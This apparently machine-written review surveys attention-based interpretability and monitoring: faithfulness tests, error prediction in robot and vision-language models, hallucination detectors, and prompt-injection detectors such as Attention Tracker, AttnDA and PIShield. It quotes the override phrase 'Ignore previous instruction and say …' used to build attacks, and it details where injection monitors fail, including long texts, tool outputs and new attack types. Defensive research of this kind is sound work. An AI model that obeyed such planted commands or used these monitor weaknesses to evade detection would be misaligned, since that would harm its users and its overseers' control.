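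Results also vary by language. With deletion, Llama 3.1 reached 80.8% on French texts but 39.1% on German ones, although the texts also came from different sources. Rewording the prompt can reverse a result. GPT-2's win rate on short film reviews was 72.7% with one prompt and 43.4% with another, though it classified barely more than half of the reviews correctly in that test. Individual figures warrant some caution, because *ICE* reports both 15.8% and 49.0% for GPT-2 on French at what appears to be the same setting.

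All of these results are for attention averaged over every layer and head. Other ways of condensing the weights can do much better or worse on the same model. Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, had Llama 3.1 answer 350 questions about short passages. They scored each method by how much better the answers held up when the words it ranked least important were removed first than when those it ranked most important were. Attention rollout scored 0.082, against −0.006 for random rankings. Their own measure, which takes the strongest weight any head gives a word in each layer and multiplies these across layers, scored 0.315, about as well as a gradient-based method that needs more computation (0.323).

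Faithfulness results from one model can't safely be applied to another, even when the models' attention is similar. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found that average attention agreed closely across language models, with r² (the share of variance they have in common) between 0.747 and 0.984. But the models agreed much less on which inputs changed the output when removed.

### Moving the attention itself

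One can also test faithfulness by changing the attention weights, rather than the text, and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (July 2026) does this with articles, prepositions and punctuation, which may help language models carry context across a sentence. If they do so by attracting attention, increasing the attention they receive should improve predictions.

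The experiment adds a fixed amount to these words' attention scores before softmax, in every layer and head. Adding 2 multiplies their exponentials by 7.4, but attention grows by a smaller factor because softmax then divides by a larger total. Measured attention on these words rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B and 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B.

Predictions did not improve reliably. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no significant gain. OPT-1.3B gained an average of 1.6 percentage points at distances of 10 to 30 tokens but lost 0.3 points at 40 to 90, so its net change was about zero. LLaMA-3.2-3B got up to 5 points worse, but that result comes from only two runs.

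By contrast, inserting new commas at clause boundaries harmed GPT-2's predictions much less than inserting random words did. The paper concludes that such words matter because of the information in their hidden states, and that the amount of attention they receive is mostly a by-product. The results fit that conclusion, but the random words also went into different positions, which could explain part of the difference.

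The paper also argues, less convincingly, that the rate at which attention declines with distance does not predict how well a model retrieves facts. Its figures for the two better models suggest the opposite, though two models are too few to settle the question. At 80 tokens, attention had fallen by 82% in OPT-1.3B and 90% in LLaMA-3.2-1B, and OPT-1.3B retrieved the right fact more often (84.0% of trials against 58.5%).

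The redistribution experiment also has limits. It confirmed the rise in attention only at a distance of five tokens, so the extra attention may not have reached the longer distances where predictions failed to improve. It also changed attention in every head at once, so harmful changes in some heads could have masked a useful change in another. A closer test for a robot would shift one selected head's attention from the bowl to the stove and check whether the arm moves toward the stove.

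### Agreement and validity

In August 2026, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, proposed a definition that covers many of these problems. They call an explanation faithful only with respect to a particular model, a set of interventions and a tolerance ξ, and they set two conditions. Agreement requires the explanation to predict the effect of each intervention:

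$$|\Delta \ell - \hat{\Delta} \ell| \leq \xi$$

Here Δℓ is the measured change in the model's output score, and $\hat{\Delta}\ell$ is the change that the explanation predicts. If the explanation predicts that hiding the bowl will lower a movement's score by 2.0 and the measured drop is 1.7, the explanation passes with a tolerance of 0.5 but fails with 0.2. The test is valid only if the model was trained on such interventions, so that the change in score doesn't merely reflect unfamiliar input.

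Agreement is a much stricter test than comprehensiveness, which requires only a good ranking. An attention weight of 0.67 doesn't predict any particular change in the output, so it can't be tested for agreement until someone specifies how to convert weights into predicted changes.

The definition also favours Steerling-8B, the model that Madsen and colleagues built, because it learned to fill in masked words and so is familiar with masked input. A robot model that never saw blanked patches in training doesn't meet the validity condition for tests that blank patches. Removing a real object from the scene comes closer to meeting the condition, unless the instruction still names that object.

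### What a pass or a fail allows

Suppose engineers test the attention head that KNOWS uses. They remove the head's top-ranked object from many kitchen scenes, repeat the test with a random object of similar size, and find that removing the top-ranked object changes the arm's movement far more often. They could then say that, in this model and on these tasks, the head picks out objects that affect the movement.

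Another head, a retrained model or a different kind of task would require repeating the test. Treating the object with the most attention as the target would also require testing whether the movement is toward or away from it, since an obstacle can alter the movement just as much as a target. Passing the test would not protect against a policy that itself moves toward the wrong bowl.

If the signal does no better than random under several kinds of removal, the engineers shouldn't cite it as the reason for a movement. If it passes with one kind and fails with another, as attention did for Llama 3.2, they don't yet have an answer. Neither result rules out using the signal as an alarm.

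## Can attention predict errors without explaining them?

An attention signal could warn of errors without explaining them, as a thermometer can show that a patient is ill without showing why. To be useful, it has to separate right outputs from wrong ones in new cases, and do so better than other signals that require similar resources. Some results in robotics are encouraging. In π0.5, one head's early attention to the target separated successful runs from failures with an AUROC of 0.93. But when researchers tried something similar on models that answer questions about images, they found almost no connection between attention and correct answers.

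### Sharp attention and correct answers

Mann and colleagues tested the common intuition that a model is more likely to be right when its attention is concentrated on one part of the image. They used LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, three vision-language models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. For each layer, they averaged the attention weights over all heads and all words of the answer to get a single attention map of the image.

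They measured the sharpness of each map in two ways. The first was entropy. For the second, they kept only the most-attended patches, counted the separate clusters these formed, and subtracted one, so a map with a single focus scores 0.

The 3,090 test items were 1,000 yes/no questions about whether an object is in the picture, 2,000 questions about counting and spatial relations, and 90 open questions. The correlation between cluster count and correctness was 0.001 (95% confidence interval −0.034 to 0.036), and entropy predicted correctness no better.

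A correlation can miss complicated patterns, so Mann and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict errors from attention. One used 11 summary features and had an accuracy of 52–55%, where guessing would give 50% if right and wrong answers were equally common. Another used the averaged attention maps from all 32 layers of LLaVA, or 18,432 numbers per answer, and reached an AUROC of 0.725. Attention therefore contains some information about errors, but a person looking at a heat map would not see it.

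The next table compares AUROCs on the yes/no questions. A hidden-state probe is a small classifier that uses the model's internal vectors to predict whether the answer is right.

| Signal | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness of attention | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Model's confidence in its answer | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Hidden-state probe, best layer | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |
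| Agreement among ten answers | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |

The first row also shows that sharpness is just as uninformative on the yes/no questions alone. This rules out the objection that the correlations mix different kinds of question and so hide a relationship that exists within each kind.

Blanking the patches that the models attended to lowered accuracy by 8 to 11 percentage points in the two models tested, so the models did rely on those patches. But a model can attend to the relevant patches and still answer wrongly. In about 15% of the wrong LLaVA answers that Mann and colleagues examined, attention formed a single tight cluster on the relevant object. In one case, the model was asked whether there was a chair, attended only to the chair, and answered "No".

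Conversely, attention was scattered in about 22% of correct answers, mostly to questions about the whole scene, such as whether it was a rainy day. An alarm for scattered attention would go off for these answers but not for the chair.

Mann and colleagues suggest that attention maps are out of date by the time the model answers. In LLaVA, attention sharpens at layer 2 and then barely changes for 28 layers, while the answer forms near the end. But PaliGemma doesn't show this pattern, yet attention sharpness predicts its errors no better than LLaVA's, so the explanation can't be complete.

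### How good are the alternatives?

Hidden-state probes look far better than attention, but their results depend heavily on the details. A linear probe on LLaVA's last layer scored only 0.620, lower than the classifier that used all the attention maps. This is hard to reconcile with the score of 0.956 for the best layer, because the layer Mann and colleagues recommend for LLaVA also appears to be the last one.

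A good probe can also predict a model's errors without explaining them. When Mann and colleagues disabled the five neurons that LLaVA's probe relied on most, the model answered only four fewer of 200 questions correctly. Disabling the top ten in Qwen2-VL had no effect on accuracy. On the yes/no questions, though, the probe was more accurate than sharpness of attention in all three models.

Repeated sampling means asking the model the same question ten times with some randomness and measuring how many of the answers agree. It needs no access to the model's internals. Its AUROC was similar in all three models, which makes it the safest choice when nobody has tested a probe on the model in question. But even when all ten answers matched, only 90.8% were correct.

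Sampling ten times also takes ten times as much computation. In the KNOWS experiments, π0.5 took 243 milliseconds to produce a plan of eight movements, which the robot executes in 0.4 seconds. Producing ten plans one after another would take 2.4 seconds, leaving the robot idle for two seconds.

On other kinds of question, the model's own confidence can be the best signal. In *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026), confidence beat the probe in three of six comparisons covering general questions about photographs and questions about text in images. For PaliGemma on general questions, confidence had an AUROC of 0.892 and the probe 0.795.

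*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* repeats the first paper's correlations, but it isn't an independent replication. It appeared a month later, from largely the same team, with the same models, data and code. The two papers differ on one result, the score of PaliGemma's probe on the 90 open questions, which is 0.834 in the first and 0.738 in the second. In the second paper, all three models have exactly the same probe scores on the open questions as on the yes/no questions, which suggests a copying error. A separate team still needs to repeat the comparison, preferably with larger models.

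### Attending to the right place and still being wrong

Sharp attention can fall on the wrong object, so a fairer test is whether it falls on the part of the image that contains the answer. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this with images in which people had marked the relevant region. The deeper layers of several model families attended more to the marked region than to the rest of the image, even when the model answered incorrectly.

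Liu and colleagues used each model's attention to find the relevant region of the image, highlighted that region and asked the question again. Accuracy improved, so the models had apparently not been using all the information they had located.

This shows that a model can attend to the right region and still answer wrongly, but it doesn't rule out using attention to predict errors. Liu and colleagues compared regions within an image, whereas a monitor has to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If the relevant region received five times the average attention in right answers and three times in wrong ones, it would stand out in both, but the difference could still help predict errors.

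Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *SPD-Faith Bench*, asked 12 models to find small differences between two photographs, such as a changed colour or a missing object. They describe two kinds of failure. The model either hardly attends to the changed region and guesses, or attends to it but describes the change incorrectly.

An attention monitor could in principle detect the guess if it were given the location of the change, but it would miss the incorrect description. How much this matters depends on how common each failure is. Lv and colleagues show example maps of these failures but don't count how often each occurs.

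They also asked each model whether the two photographs were the same and, separately, whether they were different. GPT-4o contradicted itself on 5.0% of easy pairs and 22.8% of hard ones, so a second question can reveal some errors without access to attention. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B contradicted itself less often on hard pairs (12.2%) than on easy ones (23.0%). If a model consistently misses a difference, its wrong answers will agree with each other, and both this check and repeated sampling can miss the error.

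Models can also give too little attention to something dangerous. Park, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Misses Visual Risk*, showed LLaVA-1.5 pictures of harmless objects, such as chairs, and dangerous ones, such as explosives, and asked "How can I make the item in the image?" The model gave the objects little attention, and its hidden states barely distinguished the dangerous requests from the harmless ones. Instructing it to refuse unsafe requests did not help. Adding a short description of the picture increased attention to the object and made the two kinds of request easier to tell apart.

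The description also names the object in words, so the extra attention may not have made the difference. The study is about harmful requests, which is a different problem from a robot avoiding a knife on a table. Even so, the study gives a reason not to treat low attention to an object as a sign that the object is harmless.

### Detecting invented content in text

Attention has a better record in detecting hallucinations, which are statements that a language model makes up or that its source text doesn't support. Lookback Lens, a detector from 2024, assumes that a model attends less to the source and more to its own earlier words when it invents something. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, write its signal for one head as

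$$LR = \frac{A_{resp}}{A_{ctx} + A_{resp}}$$

where $A_{ctx}$ is the average attention per token of the prompt and $A_{resp}$ is the average per token of the response so far. If these averages are 0.002 and 0.006, the ratio is 0.75. A classifier trained on labelled examples then combines the ratios from many heads, so no single head has to be reliable. *AggTruth* (2025) simplifies the idea by using only the attention that newly generated words give to the supplied passage.

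Binkowski and colleagues base their detector, SinkProbe, on attention sinks. For each head, it computes the average attention that each token receives from later tokens and keeps the few highest averages, whichever tokens they belong to. A simple classifier combines these numbers across all layers and heads.

The researchers tested the detector on four language models and seven sets of questions and mathematical problems, and it beat other attention-based detectors in the vast majority of cases. They also found that some older detectors measure nearly the same thing. One treats attention as a network of connections between tokens and computes the eigenvalues of a matrix describing it. Because tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, each eigenvalue is a token's sink score minus the attention that token gives itself.

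Sinks distort the reading of a robot monitor that measures the share of attention on an object, but SinkProbe uses them to detect hallucinations. Its classifier relied mostly on sinks with long value vectors, the ones that affect the head's output. Binkowski and colleagues warn that this association doesn't show that such sinks cause hallucinations.

Their main comparison includes only attention-based detectors, so it can't show whether hidden states would work better. Two other studies suggest that hidden states add something. In *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection*, Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2025) combined attention and hidden states by treating tokens as points in a network, attention as the links, and hidden states as information attached to the points. Their detector can reproduce earlier attention-based measures as special cases and consistently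 outperformed other leading methods.

The second is *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues, 2025). Despite the title, its detector uses hidden states from all layers of the model. It improved on existing methods across five language models and three tasks, and it could distinguish good from bad responses to the same prompt.

*Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) supplements prediction with an experiment that directly tests whether the model's answer depends on what it attended to. The method finds the layer where the attention map changes most and takes the map from just before that change. It then masks the most-attended part of the image and measures how much the probability of the same word falls. If the probability of "bowl" drops from 0.80 to 0.30, the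 word depended on that part of the image. If it only drops to 0.78, the model was probably relying on which words usually go together. The experiment requires extra computation.

### Why do the robot results look better?

Sharpness of attention was useless for predicting PaliGemma's answers, yet the share of attention on the target predicted π0.5's success well. The type of model can't fully explain this difference, because π0.5 is a version of PaliGemma with further training on robot data (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Seeing Is Not Reaching*).

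The contrast also shrinks when one compares similar signals. In tests by Darwish and colleagues on four robot models, the plain share of attention on the named objects never detected more failures than a hidden-state probe, and on three models it detected far fewer. The full OGAM monitor beat the probe on three of the four, but it uses much more than that share.

Averaging over heads may explain some of the remaining difference. Suppose a model has 32 heads, and one of them puts 0.6 of its attention on the target in successful runs and 0.1 in failed ones. The other 31 put 0.2 on the target in both. The average over all heads is then 0.212 in successful runs and 0.197 in failed ones. If each head's share also varies randomly by about 0.1 between runs, the average varies by about 0.018, which is enough to hide the difference. The one informative head would still easily separate successful runs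 from failed ones.

Mann and colleagues partly tested this by repeating their analysis with the heads that contributed most to the answer. Attention then explained at most 0.8% of the variation in correctness for LLaVA and Qwen2-VL, but 8% for PaliGemma, which corresponds to a weak but not negligible correlation of 0.28. They did not test heads chosen for locating the object in question, which is how Park and colleagues chose heads for KNOWS.

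Another difference is that Mann and colleagues measured the sharpness of attention, while most robot monitors measure attention to particular objects. Results from the KNOWS head suggest that this difference matters little over a whole run, where entropy predicted success with an AUROC of 0.76 and the share of attention on the target reached 0.78. The share did much better only early in the run, at 0.93, so the timing of the measurement may matter as much as the choice of measure.

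The tasks also differ. A robot has to locate a bowl to pick it up, and attention can show whether it has. A model asked whether a dog is wearing a collar has to locate the dog and then recognise the collar, and attention to the dog is little evidence of whether the second step succeeded. Attention should therefore be better at predicting where a robot arm goes than whether an answer is correct.

Darwish and colleagues' test of OpenVLA on 87 unfamiliar instructions provides some evidence that early attention can predict which object the arm will go to, even when the run fails. OpenVLA completed none of the instructions, but in 23 runs the arm went to the named object that best matched the task. The median share of early attention on that object was 0.26 in these runs and 0.06 in the others, and this share distinguished the two groups with an AUROC of 0.79.

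Zhang and colleagues show that a model can attend to the right object while the robot arm moves to the wrong place. They swapped the positions of the requested object and another one, then measured attention from the requested object's name in the instruction to the image. In π0.5, this attention followed the object to its new position, but the arm reached it in only 42 of 200 runs. The arm usually went to where the object had been during training.

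To find out why, they blocked two routes by which the instruction can affect the movement. In one, image positions take in information from the instruction, and movement positions then attend to the image. In the other, movement positions attend to the instruction directly. By a stricter count, the unmodified model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 runs. Blocking the route through the image cut this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. The model was using the object's new location, but a habit learned in training usually overrode it.

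Blocking the direct route hardly changed the movement positions' attention to the moved object, but the arm reached the object more than twice as often. KNOWS uses attention from the same positions, though from only one head. A monitor that relied on such attention could give nearly the same reading for two versions of the model with very different success rates.

Researchers have tested only this explanation by changing the model's internal connections. The others rest on comparisons between studies that differ in several ways. A direct test would choose heads that locate objects in one model and measure how well their attention predicts both the model's answers and its movements.

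When the objects were in their usual places, blocking the direct route made almost no difference, and the arm still reached the target in 199 of 200 runs. Habit alone would take the arm to the object's actual location in this case, so attention to the object can predict success even when the arm is following habit.

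## Does a signal calibrated in one setting hold in another?

Engineers choose a monitor's attention heads and threshold on one set of recorded cases, then run it on others. The best evidence on whether this works comes from software agents, because several teams have tried the same detector, Attention Tracker, on very different texts. Hung and colleagues built it to detect prompt injection, in which commands are planted in the data a language model processes.

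### How Attention Tracker works

The detector relies on what Hung and colleagues call the distraction effect. Under attack, certain attention heads shift their focus from the user's instruction to the planted command. Types of attack that succeeded more often also drew more attention away from the instruction.

To find the heads, they had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences and paired them with an instruction to say a random word. They made an attack version of each sentence by adding "Ignore previous instruction and say …". They kept a head if its attention to the instruction satisfied

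$$\mu_N - k\sigma_N > \mu_A + k\sigma_A$$

where μ is the mean, σ is the standard deviation, N stands for normal texts, A for attacks, and k = 4. Suppose a head's attention to the instruction averages 0.70 on normal texts and 0.20 under attack, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both cases. It passes, because 0.50 is greater than 0.40. A head that averages 0.55 on normal texts fails, because 0.35 is less than 0.40. The rule also rejects every head whose attention to the instruction rises under attack, however reliably it does so.

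In Llama 3 8B, three of the 1,024 heads pass. On deepset, a public collection of short prompts, these heads gave an AUROC of 0.986, while using all heads gave 0.821. Raising k to 5 lowered the AUROC from 0.986 to 0.869, so the best value of k lies in a narrow range. This comparison used the same dataset as the main evaluation.

The detector rejects a prompt if its focus score, the average share of attention on the instruction in the selected heads, is below a threshold. Across five models, the AUROC on the deepset dataset was 0.97 to 0.99, and Hung and colleagues concluded that the heads generalise across datasets and attacks. However, deepset contains no user instructions, so they added the kind of instruction they had used to select the heads. With 13 other instructions, one model's AUROC ranged from 0.893 to 0.972, compared with 0.979 with the original instruction.

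### From short prompts to tool outputs

Kawasaki and Lee tested the detector on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a simulated agent uses tools such as a bank account or Slack, and attackers hide commands in the tools' output. Like Hung and colleagues, they used the attention heads chosen on synthetic sentences. The average AUROC over five models was 0.97 on deepset but 0.57 on AgentDojo, only slightly better than guessing. AgentDojo scores ranged from 0.39 for Qwen2 to 0.83 for Gemma 2.

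Their replacement, AttnDA, uses all the heads and gives each its own weight (a method called linear discriminant analysis). If $f_h$ is the instruction's share of attention in head h, the score is

$$g = \sum_h w_h f_h, \qquad w_h = \frac{\mu_{A,h} - \mu_{N,h}}{(1-\varepsilon)(\sigma_{N,h}^2 + \sigma_{A,h}^2) + \varepsilon}$$

A higher score means an attack is more likely. The constant ε keeps heads that barely vary from getting very large weights. Without ε, the head that falls from 0.70 to 0.20 gets a weight of −0.50/0.005 = −100. A head that rises from 0.40 to 0.50, with the same standard deviations, gets +20. Attention Tracker would discard the second head.

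The next table gives average AUROCs for heads and weights chosen using either the synthetic sentences or training cases from the dataset itself. LLMail-Inject consists of e-mails with planted commands, and InjecAgent consists of tool outputs.

| Test data | Attention Tracker, synthetic | AttnDA, synthetic | Attention Tracker, same dataset | AttnDA, same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
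| LLMail-Inject | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

On AgentDojo, choosing new heads barely helped Attention Tracker, but AttnDA rose to 0.94. The attention weights therefore contain information about these attacks, but the original rule for selecting and averaging heads fails to extract it. The original rule works better on deepset and LLMail-Inject.

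The AgentDojo sample had only 51 cases, which Kawasaki and Lee divided between training and testing. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.94 runs from 0.84 to 1.00 and doesn't account for the uncertainty of training on so few cases. The improvement over 0.62 is probably real, but the figures could change considerably with more data. InjecAgent has a similar weakness, with only 16 harmless cases against 992 attacks.

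### Why the signal did not carry over

Tool outputs are much longer than the prompts in deepset, and length alone can lower the focus score. If an instruction has 20 tokens and each gets ten times as much attention as a data token, the instruction's share of attention is 200/300 = 0.67 with 100 data tokens. With 2,000 data tokens, it falls to 200/2,200 = 0.09, even if the data contains no injection. A short text with an injection might score 0.50, so the detector would rank the harmless long text as far more suspicious. Hung and colleagues, however, checked the effect of length and judged it negligible.

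In *PIShield*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a very large effect when they ran Attention Tracker with one threshold on four sets of short texts and two sets of long ones, with up to 10,000 words per text. The table compares Attention Tracker's error rates, in per cent, with those of their own detector, PIShield, a probe that reads the hidden state of the last token.

| Texts | Attention Tracker: false alarms | Attention Tracker: missed attacks | PIShield: false alarms | PIShield: missed attacks |
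|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenPromptInjection (short) | 0 | 53 | 1 | 0 |
| Dolly (short) | 0 | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| MMLU (short) | 0 | 59 | 0 | 1 |
| BoolQ (short) | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| MuSiQue (long) | 99 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| NarrativeQA (long) | 98 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Attention Tracker missed no attacks in the long texts because it rejected nearly everything. Moving the threshold would not have fixed this, since no single threshold kept both missed attacks and false alarms low even on the four short datasets. Zou and colleagues ran the public code, which contains the span error that Kawasaki and Lee later corrected, but an error of about one token can hardly explain a jump in false alarms from 0% to 99%.

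Long texts can also defeat defences that don't use attention. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested a model trained to resist planted commands. Attacks on this model almost never succeed on earlier benchmarks, whose texts have at most a few hundred tokens. But when the model reviewed long synthetic research papers, one simple attack succeeded every time.

Longer texts are only part of the explanation, because different heads also matter in AgentDojo. Kawasaki and Lee compared the weights that AttnDA learned on each dataset, using one model, Qwen2-1.5B. They measured similarity by cosine, which is 1 if two sets of weights point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. AgentDojo's weights had a cosine of only 0.06 to 0.17 with those from the other datasets. Weights from two resamples of AgentDojo had a cosine of 0.80 with each other, so random variation is unlikely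 to explain the difference.

Under attack, 41.7% of the heads in AgentDojo attended more to the instruction, the opposite of the distraction effect. These heads carried 27.1% of the total squared weight, compared with at most 3.6% in any other dataset. Attention Tracker's selection rule discards them all. However, there were so few cases that about a quarter of the heads had no stable direction, so the results don't support conclusions about individual heads.

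Nearly orthogonal weights don't always prevent transfer. When Kawasaki and Lee trained AttnDA for Qwen2 on AgentDojo, it still scored 0.81 to 0.86 on the other three datasets. This is probably because almost all heads shift the same way in those datasets, so many different weightings work. In AgentDojo, some heads rise and others fall, and a weighting learned elsewhere gets many of them wrong.

A good result in one setting can be misleading. A variant of AttnDA that also models how heads in the same layer vary together, trained on AgentDojo for Qwen2, scored 0.98 there, compared with 0.88 for the ordinary version. On InjecAgent it scored 0.26, meaning it usually ranked harmless cases as more suspicious than attacks. Choosing between the two versions by their AgentDojo results would therefore favor the one that fails on InjecAgent.

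### Did the attacks work?

Attention may not detect planted commands and successful attacks equally well. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) tested Attention Tracker and an adapted version of PIShield on two newer models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4. They separately compared the attacks that the model obeyed and the attacks that it ignored with the same 1,000 harmless prompts.

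| Detector and model | AUROC, successful attacks | AUROC, unsuccessful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker, Qwen3.6 | 0.949 | 0.691 |
| Attention Tracker, Gemma 4 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| PIShield, Qwen3.6 | 0.637 | 0.898 |
| PIShield, Gemma 4 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Attention Tracker detects attacks that take control of the answer better than those that fail, while PIShield does the reverse, perhaps because an obvious command is easy both to detect and to refuse. The two groups of attacks may also differ in wording, length or source, so whether an attack succeeds may not be the only cause of these gaps.

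The AgentDojo result is hard to interpret because Kawasaki and Lee counted every planted command as an attack, whether or not the model would have obeyed it. If their models ignored many of the commands, a detector of diverted attention would score poorly even when it measured attention correctly. Separating obeyed commands from ignored ones would show how much of the drop to 0.57 comes from counting ignored commands as attacks. Gupta and Tembey's test can't settle this, because it used single prompts with a clearly marked boundary between the task and the external content.

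### Hidden states can transfer worse

Hidden-state probes were often better than attention at predicting errors by robots and image models, but they don't necessarily hold up better in a new setting. Kawasaki and Lee trained a classifier on the last layer's hidden states and tested it on the same four datasets. The next table shows AUROCs averaged over models and datasets.

| Detector | Same dataset | Trained elsewhere, tested on AgentDojo | Trained on AgentDojo, tested elsewhere | All 12 transfers |
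|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| AttnDA | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Hidden-state classifier | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.58 |

The hidden-state classifier performs best of the three in its original setting but by far the worst in others. Kawasaki and Lee suggest this is because it has more parameters to fit and because hidden states contain more information about a dataset's particular words and topics. Attention shares omit most of that information, so a method that uses them may be less likely to fit patterns specific to one dataset.

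*The Agent Knew* (2026) describes a detector that reads an agent's internal states and was trained on a benchmark other than AgentDojo. When its threshold was set to flag 10% of harmless actions on AgentDojo, it caught only 7% of the actions caused by planted commands in one model and 9% in another, slightly worse than random flagging. Training on other tasks from AgentDojo raised these figures to 89% and 88%.

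PIShield, however, is also a hidden-state probe, and it worked on both short and long texts. Zou and colleagues trained it on texts of widely varying length, up to 10,000 words, and chose the layer that performed best on held-out data. That was not the last layer, which Kawasaki and Lee used in their comparison. The variety of the training data and the choice of layer may therefore matter more for transfer than whether a detector uses attention or hidden states.

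### The memory cost

Reading attention from long inputs also takes a lot of memory. In Kawasaki and Lee's test, storing the attention weights raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes for an input of 2,048 tokens, while the hidden-state classifier needed 2.2. The number of weights grows with the square of the input's length, so if the weights account for the whole 7.9-gigabyte increase, storing them for an input of 10,000 tokens would take almost 190 gigabytes. Memory limits also restricted Kawasaki and Lee to two of AgentDojo's four groups of tasks, which left them with 51 cases.

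Most of this overhead is avoidable. The detector needs only the last token's attention weights, which are 2,048 numbers per head instead of 2,048² ≈ 4.2 million. Kawasaki and Lee leave this optimization to future work, but Park and colleagues' robot filter already recomputes only the weights it needs.

### What needs checking in a new setting

A threshold can fail in a new setting even if the ranking of cases stays the same. Suppose harmless texts score around 0.8, attacks score around 0.4, and the threshold is 0.6. If texts in the new setting are longer and this lowers all scores by 0.3, attacks still score below harmless texts and the AUROC remains 1, but the detector now rejects every text. The opposite error also occurs. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports a benchmark on which Attention Tracker had an AUROC of 1.00 but missed 69% of attacks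 at the threshold used.

If the scores have only shifted, a sample of harmless cases from the new setting is enough to set a new threshold for false alarms. Those cases must be separate from the test data. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) points out that choosing the threshold on the test data favours the detector, since a real deployment must fix it in advance.

If the scores for harmless and attacked cases overlap, a new threshold can't separate them, and engineers need examples of both to choose new heads or weights. A different kind of attack can make this necessary even when the harmless texts stay the same. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Attention Tracker with a fixed threshold caught some attacks from one automatic generator but struggled with those from another.

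### Which changes would a robot monitor face?

Attention signals in robots have kept working in some new settings. Jeong and colleagues' navigation monitor detected almost as large a share of failures in new environments as in known ones. The KNOWS head, which Park and colleagues chose from four runs of one type of task, also predicted success on longer tasks. But in both cases the model and the cameras stayed the same.

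The signal depends on the camera. Park and colleagues found that attention to the target was weaker in the wrist camera's image than in the main camera's, probably because the target is often out of view while the hand is far away. A monitor would need a separate threshold for each camera, and moving a camera could make its threshold wrong.

Disturbances to the image can also weaken a signal. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) trained a hidden-state probe to recognise the steps before a failure when something blocked part of the camera's view. Its AUROC was 0.972 for blocked views but 0.689 when the camera shook. The probe was impractical despite its high score on blocked views, because it averaged 3.32 warnings per undisturbed run.

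Moved or unfamiliar objects also make other signals less reliable. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a detector that averaged an AUROC of 0.866 across 12 sets of altered tasks, but only 0.640 on one set with changed object positions. It also notes that a run can be unusual for a model and still succeed. New lighting, for instance, changes every image patch, so it can change the attention weights even when the robot succeeds. A monitor that compares attention with old recordings could then stop a robot that is doing well.

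Rewording the instructions also affects how well the robot performs. Darwish and colleagues tested four models, which completed all ten tasks with the original instructions but had success rates of 48% to 92% with reworded ones. They set their monitor's threshold using successful runs with reworded instructions, so the monitor's good results don't show how a threshold based only on the original wording would perform.

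A model update can change both the threshold and which attention heads to monitor. With the same stop rule and tasks, the calibrated threshold was 1.79 for OpenVLA-OFT and 2.83 for UniVLA. A team that switched from OpenVLA-OFT to UniVLA and kept the old threshold would get more false stops. Attention Tracker's selection rule picked 19 heads in Qwen3.6 and 12 in Gemma 4. Qwen3.6 also computes full attention in only every fourth layer, so heads selected from the other layers of an older model may have no counterpart in it.

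Setting the threshold on successful runs can guarantee a limit on false stops, but only if new runs come from the same conditions. Even then, securing the guarantee can lower detection. Darwish and colleagues' main method has no such guarantee, and when they used a version that does, which sets aside some successes for calibration, detection fell from 87% to 76% on OpenVLA-OFT and from 96% to 84% on UniVLA.

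Some newer methods are designed to prepare monitors for changed conditions. *SAFECAST* (2026) adds altered cases to both the training and the calibration of a hidden-state probe, which improved failure detection under new conditions. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calculates limits on a probe's rates of missed failures and false alarms. On unseen tasks, these limits held in up to 86% of test runs, compared with at most 21% for earlier methods, but even in the best case they failed in about one run in seven.

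## What does head redundancy do to a monitor that reads a few heads?

Some attention monitors read very few heads. KNOWS reads one, and Attention Tracker reads three of the 1,024 in Llama 3 8B. Other heads in the same model may be able to do the same work. This redundancy makes the model more robust, but a monitor that reads a fixed set of heads doesn't detect when others take over.

### How many heads can a model lose?

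Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, switched off heads in a translation model and in BERT without retraining either. In the part of the translation model that processes the source sentence, only 8 of 96 heads made a statistically significant difference when removed alone, and in four of those eight cases the translations improved.

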